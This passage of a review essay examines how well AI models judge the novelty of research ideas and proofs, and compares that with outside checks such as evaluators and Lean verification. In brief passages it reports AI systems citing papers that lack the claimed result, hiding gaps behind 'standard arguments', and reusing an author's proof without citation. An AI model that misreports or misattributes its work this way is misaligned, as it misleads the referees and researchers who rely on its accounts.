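| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
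| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 50, so every judge did better than chance on single ideas. On pairs with a generated idea, Sonnet 4.5 was right 61% of the time when it chose one. Its overall score on these pairs was 39.6%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because it tied on 35% of them and ties count as wrong. Still, these should be easy cases, since the human-written ideas come from opposite ends of the conference's ratings and their reviewers did not contradict one another about novelty.

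The judges differ by 20 points on single human-written ideas, but all except Sonnet 4.5 are within five points of one another on human-written pairs. GPT-5.4 is among the weaker judges of single ideas but among the best at comparing two. A judge of a single idea has to decide how much originality is enough, and GPT-5.4 seems to have required too much, because it mislabelled more of the novel papers than of the others. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the warning about haphazard combinations and two other cautions, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose from 66.6 to 76.6, while Opus 4.6's fell by 6.7 points. Some of the instability in judging single ideas therefore comes from changes in strictness, which need not make a judge any worse at ranking ideas.

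### One sentence about reviewers

Strictness can't explain the results for pairs, where the judge only has to choose between two ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues compared two short prompts. In the "reviewer prompt", they told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one of the ideas novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. In the "plain prompt", they only asked which idea was novel.

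With the reviewer prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the human-written idea over the generated one in 93.5% of pairs. With the plain prompt, it chose the human-written idea in only 40.9% and the generated idea in about half. The labels count the human-written idea as the correct answer. The model's verdict changed between prompts in 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%), and two coin tosses would differ about half the time. This inconsistency doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, because at most one of two different verdicts on the same pair can be right.

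Arguably, the judge is answering a different question under each prompt. The reviewer prompt defines novelty as what conference reviewers would consider novel, while the plain prompt leaves it undefined. An untried mixture of fashionable methods is literally new, even if no reviewer would be impressed. Sternlicht and colleagues accept that the prompts aren't equivalent, but point out that a developer could reasonably choose either. Someone who sees only the resulting score can't tell which question the judge answered.

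The reviewer prompt raised every judge's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea, and Opus 4.6 got all 154 right. On human-written pairs, the prompt made almost no difference to any judge's accuracy, if ties count as half right. The mention of reviewers may have led the judges to look for the idea that somebody had submitted to a conference. If so, the pairs with a generated idea would test whether judges can recognise machine-written ideas, which they could do without knowing much about novelty.

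Sternlicht and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of writing style by converting every idea into a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, but the pattern remained. Opus 4.6 was right about 96% of the pairs with the reviewer prompt, and GPT-5.4 fell to 22% with the plain prompt. However, the plans keep the content of the ideas, which may still make generated ideas recognisable, for example because they are vaguer.

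A judge's apparent stability also depends on the ideas used to test it. On human-written pairs, switching from the reviewer prompt to the plain one lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about seven points and Opus 4.6's by about 21. Much of Opus 4.6's drop came from ties, which rose from 11% to 36% of pairs. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy fell by less than nine points. A developer who tested both judges on published papers would probably have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, but it was much less stable on generated ideas.

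Developers also use these judges to claim that one system has more novel ideas than another. Sternlicht and colleagues imitated such comparisons by pairing ideas from Opus 4.5 with ideas from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1. Changing the prompt altered between 13% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, preferred Opus 4.5's ideas in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and in 66.9% with the reviewer prompt, so the choice of prompt could have determined whether a developer reported a clear win for Opus 4.5.

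Many of these pairs were presumably close, so some verdicts might have changed even if the same prompt had been run twice. The changes also partly cancelled out. When GPT models were the judges, at least 13% of individual verdicts changed, but the stronger system's overall share of wins moved by at most 7.1 points. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two systems over many ideas, but a research system deciding which of its own results to report needs individual verdicts to be right.

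### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

No reviewer had read the generated ideas, so their labels rest on the assumption that a single attempt by a model more than a year old is less novel than a top-10% ICLR paper that reviewers praised for its originality. This seems plausible, but there could be exceptions. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing which ideas a model had written. They included 25 pairs that Opus 4.6, their strongest judge, had got wrong, because exceptions were most likely among these. The professor chose the human-written idea in all 30 pairs and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

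If one in ten such pairs had been an exception, a reliable expert would have had about a 4% chance of finding none in 30. The assumption is probably right most of the time, at least by this professor's standard. But the professor had the same instructions as the judges, including the warning about haphazard combinations, and dismissed several generated ideas as generic mixtures of known methods. An expert with a looser definition of novelty might have judged some of them novel.

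The definition also affects how well the judges perform. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the warning from the prompt, every judge did worse on pairs that included a generated idea, while results on human-written pairs mostly stayed the same. The models apparently tend to credit untried combinations unless the prompt tells them not to. Language models can easily produce many such combinations, so a judge that credits them will approve far too many ideas.

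The assumption is weaker for ideas from better models. Measured against the labels, Opus 4.6 made far more errors when GPT-5.4 wrote the ideas. Either GPT-5.4's ideas were sometimes as novel as the human ones, or Opus 4.6 was more likely to overrate their novelty. The professor picked the human idea in all four such pairs in the sample, but four pairs are too few to show which explanation is right.

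### More reasoning and more reading

To test whether the judges fail because they reason too little, Sternlicht and colleagues switched five of them from high to low reasoning effort (Sonnet 4.5 has no such setting). Across the whole study, this usually made little difference. On single human-written ideas, Opus 4.6 lost 6.7 points and GPT-5.1 lost 4.9, but GPT-5.4 gained 6.0.

Judges might also fail because they don't know the relevant literature. To test this, the researchers gave the judges five abstracts of related work for each idea. The abstracts raised GPT-5.4's score on single human-written ideas by 6.0 points and Opus 4.5's by 5.8, but Opus 4.6's score hardly changed. The largest significant gain in any test was 16 points, which was smaller than the largest gain from switching to the reviewer prompt.

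Retrieval also created new errors. Reviewers had praised one paper for combining two known mathematical tools, and GPT-5.4 at first agreed that it was novel. After reading an abstract about each tool, it dismissed the paper as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another case, GPT-5.4 correctly described a generated idea about modelling taste and smell as a broad mixture of known components. It then read five abstracts, found that none covered the whole idea, and called it novel. The prompt included an instruction to judge the idea against the supplied papers, and GPT-5.4 seems to have disregarded its prior knowledge.

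Sternlicht and colleagues picked these cases because retrieval had done harm, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Across the full set of single ideas they came from, GPT-5.4's overall score rose by about two points with retrieval, which means the abstracts corrected at least about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

The five abstracts might have been the wrong ones, so Sternlicht and colleagues set up a stronger judge using GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, with unlimited preprint searches and a very high reasoning budget. On the set that included generated ideas, its macro-F1 was 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Two purpose-built novelty checkers that search the literature also did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt. However, all the searches excluded papers from roughly the six months before the conference deadline, to prevent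 the judges from finding the submissions themselves. This would also have hidden some of the most relevant earlier work.

### Good reasons, poor scores

A model that misjudges an idea's novelty may still explain its judgement as an expert would. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) examined both judgements and explanations with RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers in those years scored novelty separately. Schopf and Färber kept papers whose novelty scores differed by at most one point, averaged each paper's scores and converted the result to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach, and combined the reviewers' comments into a single justification.

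Seven models then read each summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, scored the idea and explained the score. GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 on the 277 test ideas, but choosing one of the five scores at random would give about 18.5. No model identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest score, and most of the scores the models gave were 3 or 4.

Macro-F1 understates the models' performance because it gives the 15 ideas in the lowest category as much weight as the 87 in the middle one. GPT-5's scores differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 points on average, compared with about 1.44 for random guessing. But always answering 3 would have been more accurate than GPT-5, with an average difference of 0.86 points.

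The explanations were much better. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its claims lacked support in the material it had read. Schopf and Färber conclude that models reason about novelty much as experts do but fail to turn their reasoning into an accurate score.

GPT-5 may have matched the reviewers' reasons simply by listing many points. For every point the reviewers made about earlier work, it added more than one of its own. A reviewer may need only one or two decisive objections, and a model that lists everything will usually include them. Deciding how much each point matters is harder. A model can identify that an idea combines two known methods and still be unable to judge whether the combination deserves a 2 or a 4. GPT-4.1 matched the two sets of reasons, so these percentages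 also depend on another model's judgement.

The reference scores have problems too. ICLR asked its reviewers to rate "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", so an original but unimportant paper could get a low score. The models' instructions mentioned only novelty, in wording that the reviewers had never used. Some of the disagreement may come from this mismatch.

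Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, repeated the test with newer models and found no improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 had a macro-F1 of 17.1 and GPT-5.4 had 15.1. They suspected that models' internal activations contain more accurate judgments than their answers do, so they trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the reviewers' score from an open-weight model's activations at the end of its reasoning. This method, called probing, reached a macro-F1 between 20.0 and 25.2, depending on the model. It also did better than training the models themselves to give the reviewers' score.

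The models therefore seem to contain some information about novelty that their answers don't reflect, but not much, since 25.2 is only about seven points above random guessing. This information also seems unlikely to come from the reasoning. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the classifier scored 22.7 using activations from the start of the reasoning and 24.4 using those from the end, with lower scores in between. Most of the information the classifier could use was therefore present before the model had compared the idea with anything step by step.

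In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared models' written assessments of novelty with those of reviewers for 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They concluded that current models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty. However, the models saw only the passages in which researchers described their own contributions, without any related work, so they had little to check claims of novelty against.

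### Research questions that experts found obvious

A vague idea can sound novel because nobody knows whether it would work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) avoids this problem by testing research questions, which come before any method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent and relatively well-cited computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

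The judges gave GPT-5.5's best question an average originality score of 2.79, compared with 2.03 for the paper's own question. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the paper's in 27.2% of cases when they scored questions one at a time, and in 49.1% when they saw the questions together. As in the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, changing the presentation changed many of the verdicts.

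These comparisons favour the models, because they set the best of five questions, by the judge's own scores, against a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and the judge never gave ties, one of the model's questions would still come first five times out of six. The judges' preference therefore means little until someone compares it with an expert's. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked two experts to do this for 50 cases, without telling them which question came from GPT-5.5. This is how often the experts and the judges found each question less obvious:

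| | GPT-5.5's question | The authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the authors' questions overall, while both models preferred GPT-5.5's. But the experts agreed on only 60% of the cases. Given how often each preferred the authors' questions, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was only about 0.2. The authors also had the benefit of hindsight, because each of their questions came from a finished paper.

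The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and amounted to small changes to one of the background papers. The judges could recognise this when prompted to consider it. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges which question depended less on its background papers, Gemini chose the authors' question in 82% of the 50 cases and DeepSeek in 90%. A standard text-similarity measure did not detect the problem, because the authors' questions were on average closer in wording to the background papers than the models' were.

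The judges may even give narrower questions higher scores. Sinhahajari and colleagues rewrote Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt to make it generate broader questions. The new questions were broader, but Gemini's average originality score for the best ones fell from 2.39 to 1.90. In a second test with 50 cases, the experts agreed that the new questions were broader but still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases. A system that used this judge to improve its questions could therefore learn to make them narrower.

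Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness explains the experts' verdicts. Their evidence is that the question the models chose as broader was the one Expert 1 chose as less obvious in 72% to 76% of cases. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78%. The models can recognise a flaw that the experts care about, but it is unclear whether asking about it would help them judge individual questions.

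### How far the evidence reaches

The claim that current models cannot judge novelty at all is too strong. Sternlicht and colleagues tested six judges, and five of them chose correctly in about 80% of human-written pairs. The best judge of single ideas had a macro-F1 of 80.5. But the novel papers in that test were also among the conference's highest-rated, and the less novel ones were among its lowest, so a model that could only tell good papers from bad ones would also have done well.

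Even if Opus 4.6 can recognise novelty, it would not be accurate enough to filter a large number of candidates. Its scores on single human-written ideas imply that it correctly identified about 83% of the novel papers and 78% of the others. Both rates are close to the 80% assumed in the earlier example, where only 17% of the results the judge flagged as new were new, because new results were rare.

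Nearly all this evidence comes from computer science, and most of it from machine learning. Models are trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, but the field changes quickly and its reviewers often disagree, so it is hard to guess whether models would judge novelty better or worse in a field such as organic chemistry.

An older benchmark, SchNovel, covers more fields but uses a much weaker definition of novelty. Lin, Peng and Fang built it from 15,000 pairs of papers in six fields (*Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, 2024). The papers in each pair were published two to ten years apart, and the later one counts as more novel. By this rule, a routine paper from 2023 would count as more novel than the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

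With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the later paper in 64% of computer science pairs but only 55% of mathematics pairs and 54% of quantitative biology pairs. Lin and colleagues then gave it similar papers and told it that a paper is generally more novel if the similar papers are more recent. Accuracy rose to 72% in computer science and 65% in biology, but only to 58% in mathematics. Since the later paper was always the right answer, this instruction was a strong hint, and some of the improvement must reflect better guesses about dates. The researchers suggest that mathematics was harder because the field changes more slowly, or because the model had seen too little of it or struggled with the symbols. GPT-4o-mini is now old and weak, so the gap between fields may have changed.

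Newer models could also overcome the other problems, but the results so far show no steady improvement. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5 at judging single ideas, while GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.1. Almost no published results seem to cover models released since mid-2026. The exception is Sternlicht and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they changed the model, the search tool and the reasoning budget at once, so the test doesn't show how well the model judges novelty by itself. They also didn't report whether its verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt. The critics' main objection would still hold unless a newer model both scored higher and gave the same verdicts when the prompt was reworded.

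## The case for replacing the model's opinion with an outside check

A model's opinion is a poor basis for claiming a discovery if it changes when someone rewords the question. Some researchers therefore leave that opinion out of the decision, letting the model produce as many candidates as it can and testing them by other means. On this view, a system with poor judgement can still make discoveries, provided the test is reliable and takes little effort to run.

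An exact test also avoids false alarms, which can far outnumber real finds when good results are rare, even if the judge is fairly accurate. If only one candidate in 10,000 is good, the test would pick out that one and nothing else. If each test costs a fraction of a cent, testing the other 9,999 wastes little money.

### Propose, run, score, repeat

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, works this way. Its developers gave it the cap set problem, among others. This problem uses a grid with three positions in each direction, where lines that leave one side re-enter on the other. The aim is to find the largest number of points you can choose so that no three lie on a line. The answer is four in two dimensions, but nobody knows it for eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points.

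People first supply a description of the problem, a program with one function left open, and an evaluator. For cap sets, the program builds a set by adding points one at a time, and the open function decides which point to try next. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a few earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model to write a new version.
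3. It runs the program with the new version.
4. The evaluator scores the result. Valid versions go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

Any two points in the grid have exactly one third point that would complete a line, so the evaluator only has to check, for each pair in the set, that the set doesn't contain that third point. For a set of 512 points, that means checking 130,816 pairs, which takes a computer very little time. FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any that mathematicians had constructed before.

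FunSearch doesn't ask the language model whether a function looks promising. The model needs some skill, because random changes to a program usually break it, but the search can work even if most of the model's suggestions are bad. A greater danger is that the search settles too early on one fairly good approach. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, so that approaches that improve slowly aren't immediately displaced.

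AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses a similar loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system's two main parts as a generator, which changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language and returns only correct, top-scoring programs to the database. It can also preserve variety by taking account of features such as program length and complexity.

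The loop still needs good judgement, but people exercise it once, when they write the evaluator, rather than on each output. The computer can then apply the evaluator to any number of candidates. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The search could violate any constraint they left out.

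### What a Lean proof establishes

A proof has no score that a search could gradually improve, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in Lean. The writer states the theorem and breaks the argument into steps so basic that the computer can verify each one. If the file compiles without extra axioms or the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, the stated theorem follows from Lean's basic assumptions, even if the system that wrote the file is unreliable.

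Until recently, formalising proofs was too slow for most research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, describes how quickly that changed in 2026. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had worked. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same in 30 hours. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. About a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs. If this continues, most new mathematics could soon go through a check far stricter than ordinary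 refereeing.

But Lean checks only the statement in the file, and a person still has to confirm that it matches the one in the paper. If the file's definition of a prime number accidentally includes 1, a theorem about primes in that file may be valid but not the intended one. Aletheia's fifty correct but pointless answers to Erdős problems show how easily a system can prove the wrong statement.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, provide the most prominent example of the strength and the limits of a Lean proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. Proving any one of the four statements in the official description would settle the problem. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved C and D, the two statements that breakdown can occur.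 In its solution, a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The system's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

A mathematician can confirm that the theorem is true by comparing the Lean statement and its definitions with the official description, which is far less work than following a dense 166-page paper. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness", which is reasonable for the theorem but doesn't extend to the paper.

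### When the paper and the code differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments. They first show how this can happen with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the false factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof was correct even though the argument Astra had been asked to translate was wrong.

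The method makes it likely that the final proof will depart from the original argument. A model drafts a Lean proof, the computer checks it, and the model revises the draft until it compiles. Nothing in the loop rewards the model for keeping to the original argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the model can only succeed by departing from it.

One of the two mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail concerns Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. Given a function F, the lemma gives the function whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. The paper bounds the size of this function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

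The extra derivative comes from how the Lean code adds up waves. Both arguments break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and work only if the sum of the waves' contributions is finite. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and 3 is the smallest whole power that gives a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean code uses a fourth power, which requires F to have one more derivative. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the lemma, although it was evidently strong enough for the rest of the Lean proof.

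The other mismatch is in a bound on the pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper also cites a known theorem at a point where the Lean code uses a different argument that doesn't require it.

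Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore makes no difference to anyone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. It does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 or learn a method from the paper, because the Lean code has not checked the lemma as the paper states it.

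Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. But the translation result concerns the worst cases, so programs could still translate most papers well, and the successes Quanta Magazine reports suggest they are getting better at it.

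### Systems without an outside check

Many systems still write proofs in ordinary prose and have no formal check. Their developers often make up for this by having models check the proofs more times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad problems, includes a test in which a single model writes 128 attempts at a proof and then checks each distinct proof 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks produce a usable verdict and all the usable verdicts give it full marks.

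Requiring a proof to pass every check is very strict if the checks are independent. If each check has a 10% chance of detecting a mistake, a flawed proof would pass 60 checks about once in 550 tries. The rule would also reject many correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, only 55% of correct proofs would pass. But the checks all come from the model that wrote the proof, and if it has never learned that a certain step is invalid, it could make the same mistake in every check.

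Other developers use several different models to check results. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes one attempt in which Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely claimed to have settled a problem with the value 3/5 and to have shown that a known limit of 2/3 could be improved. The system sent the attempt to three reviewers, and the Gemini and GPT reviewers rejected it on mathematical grounds. The Claude reviewer did not respond because of a technical error, and the system recorded this as a rejection. The stored record looked like a unanimous verdict from three reviewers when only two had read the proof. The error did no harm here, but it would have counted against a correct proof too.

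Models can detect some flaws. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of problems in proofs from withdrawn conference submissions. Human reviewers had pointed out a flaw in some of these proofs and described the others as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one 81% of the time. This shows that the model can rank proofs, but not that it is well calibrated. It was instructed to assume that every proof has some problem, so its scores don't indicate how likely a proof is to be correct.

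### First Proof

In First Proof, a series of tests, AI systems submit research-level proofs and specialists check them. For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less. No model could look up the answers, because the researchers had never made them public and kept them encrypted until 13 February 2026.

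OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that, based on experts' feedback, at least five of the attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had at first believed that its answer to problem 2, a question in representation theory, was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several other attempts were still under review.

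If OpenAI was equally confident about the other five from the start, at least one of the six proofs it favoured failed. A well-calibrated person who was 80% sure of each proof would expect about one failure in six, so one error doesn't show overconfidence. But OpenAI gave no numerical confidence for any of the ten, and the confidence it did express was that of its staff and the experts they consulted. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts, and OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not properly controlled. The episode shows how much OpenAI relied on outside specialists to find out which proofs were right, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could have identified them itself.

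The organisers ran the second round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four systems, and about 30 specialists refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees often complained that a submission explained the routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest step. Some submissions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.

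More elaborate systems did better but cost more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its agent produced acceptable proofs for six problems, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems in its comparison for about $12 each. Both still needed referees to establish which proofs were right.

The third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, penalised overconfidence. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could score below zero, whereas a blank or an openly partial answer scored zero. Suppose a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A system with probability p of being right would expect to score 2p − 1 by submitting, so it should submit only if p is above one half. To do well, a system has to write proofs and also judge how likely they are to be right.

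*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of problems on which the referees counted each system as correct:

| System | Correct, out of ten problems |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems, and three of the five it submitted (60%) were correct. Astra was right on seven of the ten, so at least 70% of its submissions were correct. Being selective therefore did not make Siege's submissions more reliable than Astra's, though it may have spared referees some wrong proofs. With ten problems and no stated probabilities, these results indicate calibration only roughly. They do suggest that a proof submitted by one of the best systems is more likely to be right than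 wrong, which was far from true of the 200 answers that Aletheia's graders assessed.

### What a passing score leaves open

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, and an evaluator's score shows whether one solution beats another on a chosen measure, but neither can establish novelty without a record of what people already knew. FunSearch's set of 512 points could be recognised as new because mathematicians had kept track of the largest known sets. Such records exist for many optimisation problems, but they can go out of date. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source rival matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Where it only matched them, it had reached a known record again, and an evaluator without the latest record could not have distinguished that from a new one. A better score can also come from running an old method for longer.

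A proof usually has no numerical record to beat. In the second round of First Proof, three systems solved problem 2 by adapting the problem author's earlier proof of a similar result. Several submissions followed the earlier paper line by line and even reused its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism. A Lean version could have passed every check, because Lean does not compare a proof with the literature. The organisers had to ask referees separately about novelty and attribution.

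The significance of a result depends on whoever chose the problem. In the first round, Abouzaid and colleagues deliberately tested only the last stage of research, when the question is already clear. They think most of what matters in modern mathematics is working out what to ask and building a framework for answering it. Many of their ten questions came from lemmas in larger works and were not important enough to publish separately. By the second round, the organisers still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures.

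The Navier–Stokes result also depended on people choosing the problem. The Clay Institute had picked it 26 years earlier, and OpenAI's staff moved agents to it after seeing progress on a related problem, because they thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising. The question was important and the answer correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that the paper did not yet teach mathematicians much, though it could help the field after serious rewriting.

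Supporters of outside checks could reply that this is a sensible division of labour. Mathematicians have plenty of unanswered questions they consider important, and a system that answers them reliably doesn't need to choose its own. This argument is weaker for discoveries that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents exchanged 4.9 million messages while working on the problems OpenAI had chosen. If one of those messages contained an idea that could transform another field, a program that checks proofs of the Navier–Stokes statement would not have identified it.

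### When the measure is the goal

In engineering, these limits often matter much less. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. If a new scheduling program lets a company do the same work with fewer machines, the company benefits even if somebody else invented the method years ago. The score also captures much of the program's practical significance, because it measures how much machine time the company saves. A model's judgement, or an expert's opinion of the program's elegance, would add little.

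This is a strong argument wherever the measure closely matches what people want. But a good test score may not carry over to real use. FunSearch also produced rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Its rules did better than the standard first-fit and best-fit rules on simulated data and on established test problems. Managers of a warehouse with a different mix of items would have to run their own comparison before switching, and they might also care about how long staff take to find each item, which the number of bins doesn't measure.

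## The case that only a research community can judge significance

A scheduling program that saves machine time is valuable whatever people think of it, but pure mathematics rarely has a measure like time saved. Mathematicians value a theorem because it answers a question they care about, or because its proof gives them a method they can use elsewhere. Some researchers therefore hold that a result becomes significant through what other people understand and build on, and that no system alone can settle whether a result is significant.

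This view claims that a research community determines which results are significant, and that only the community can recognise them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Pollsters can predict the outcome of an election that only voters can decide, and a model might likewise predict which results mathematicians will take up, much as Scientific Judge predicts citations. Defending the view therefore requires evidence that models predict badly, or an argument that a prediction can't replace people's understanding of the result.

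OpenAI's 2026 mathematical results are the best test case so far because many of them concern problems that specialists have cared about for decades.

### From one conjecture to 372 families of results

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The four corners of a square give four such pairs, while four points forming two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured an answer for large numbers of points and offered a prize for a proof or disproof. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called this a "spectacular solution".

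Other mathematicians soon found uses for the disproof. OpenAI's August post, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, lists five later papers that it inspired. In one of them, Thomas Bloom and three colleagues show that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. Roughly, the conjecture is that a large set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. OpenAI compiled the list itself, but on the community view, five papers in about three months are better evidence of significance than any praise on the day of the announcement.

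The August post also announced ten new results from an internal version of Astra, on topics that include sphere packing, group theory and a lattice problem related to newer kinds of encryption. OpenAI describes the ten as a selection. It relies on the community's judgement to support their significance, noting that each problem is of substantial interest to the mathematicians who work in that area.

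In September, OpenAI said that a model had solved more than 100 further problems, but did not say which. By then many mathematicians were angry about how AI companies were treating their subject. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

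On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and each used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

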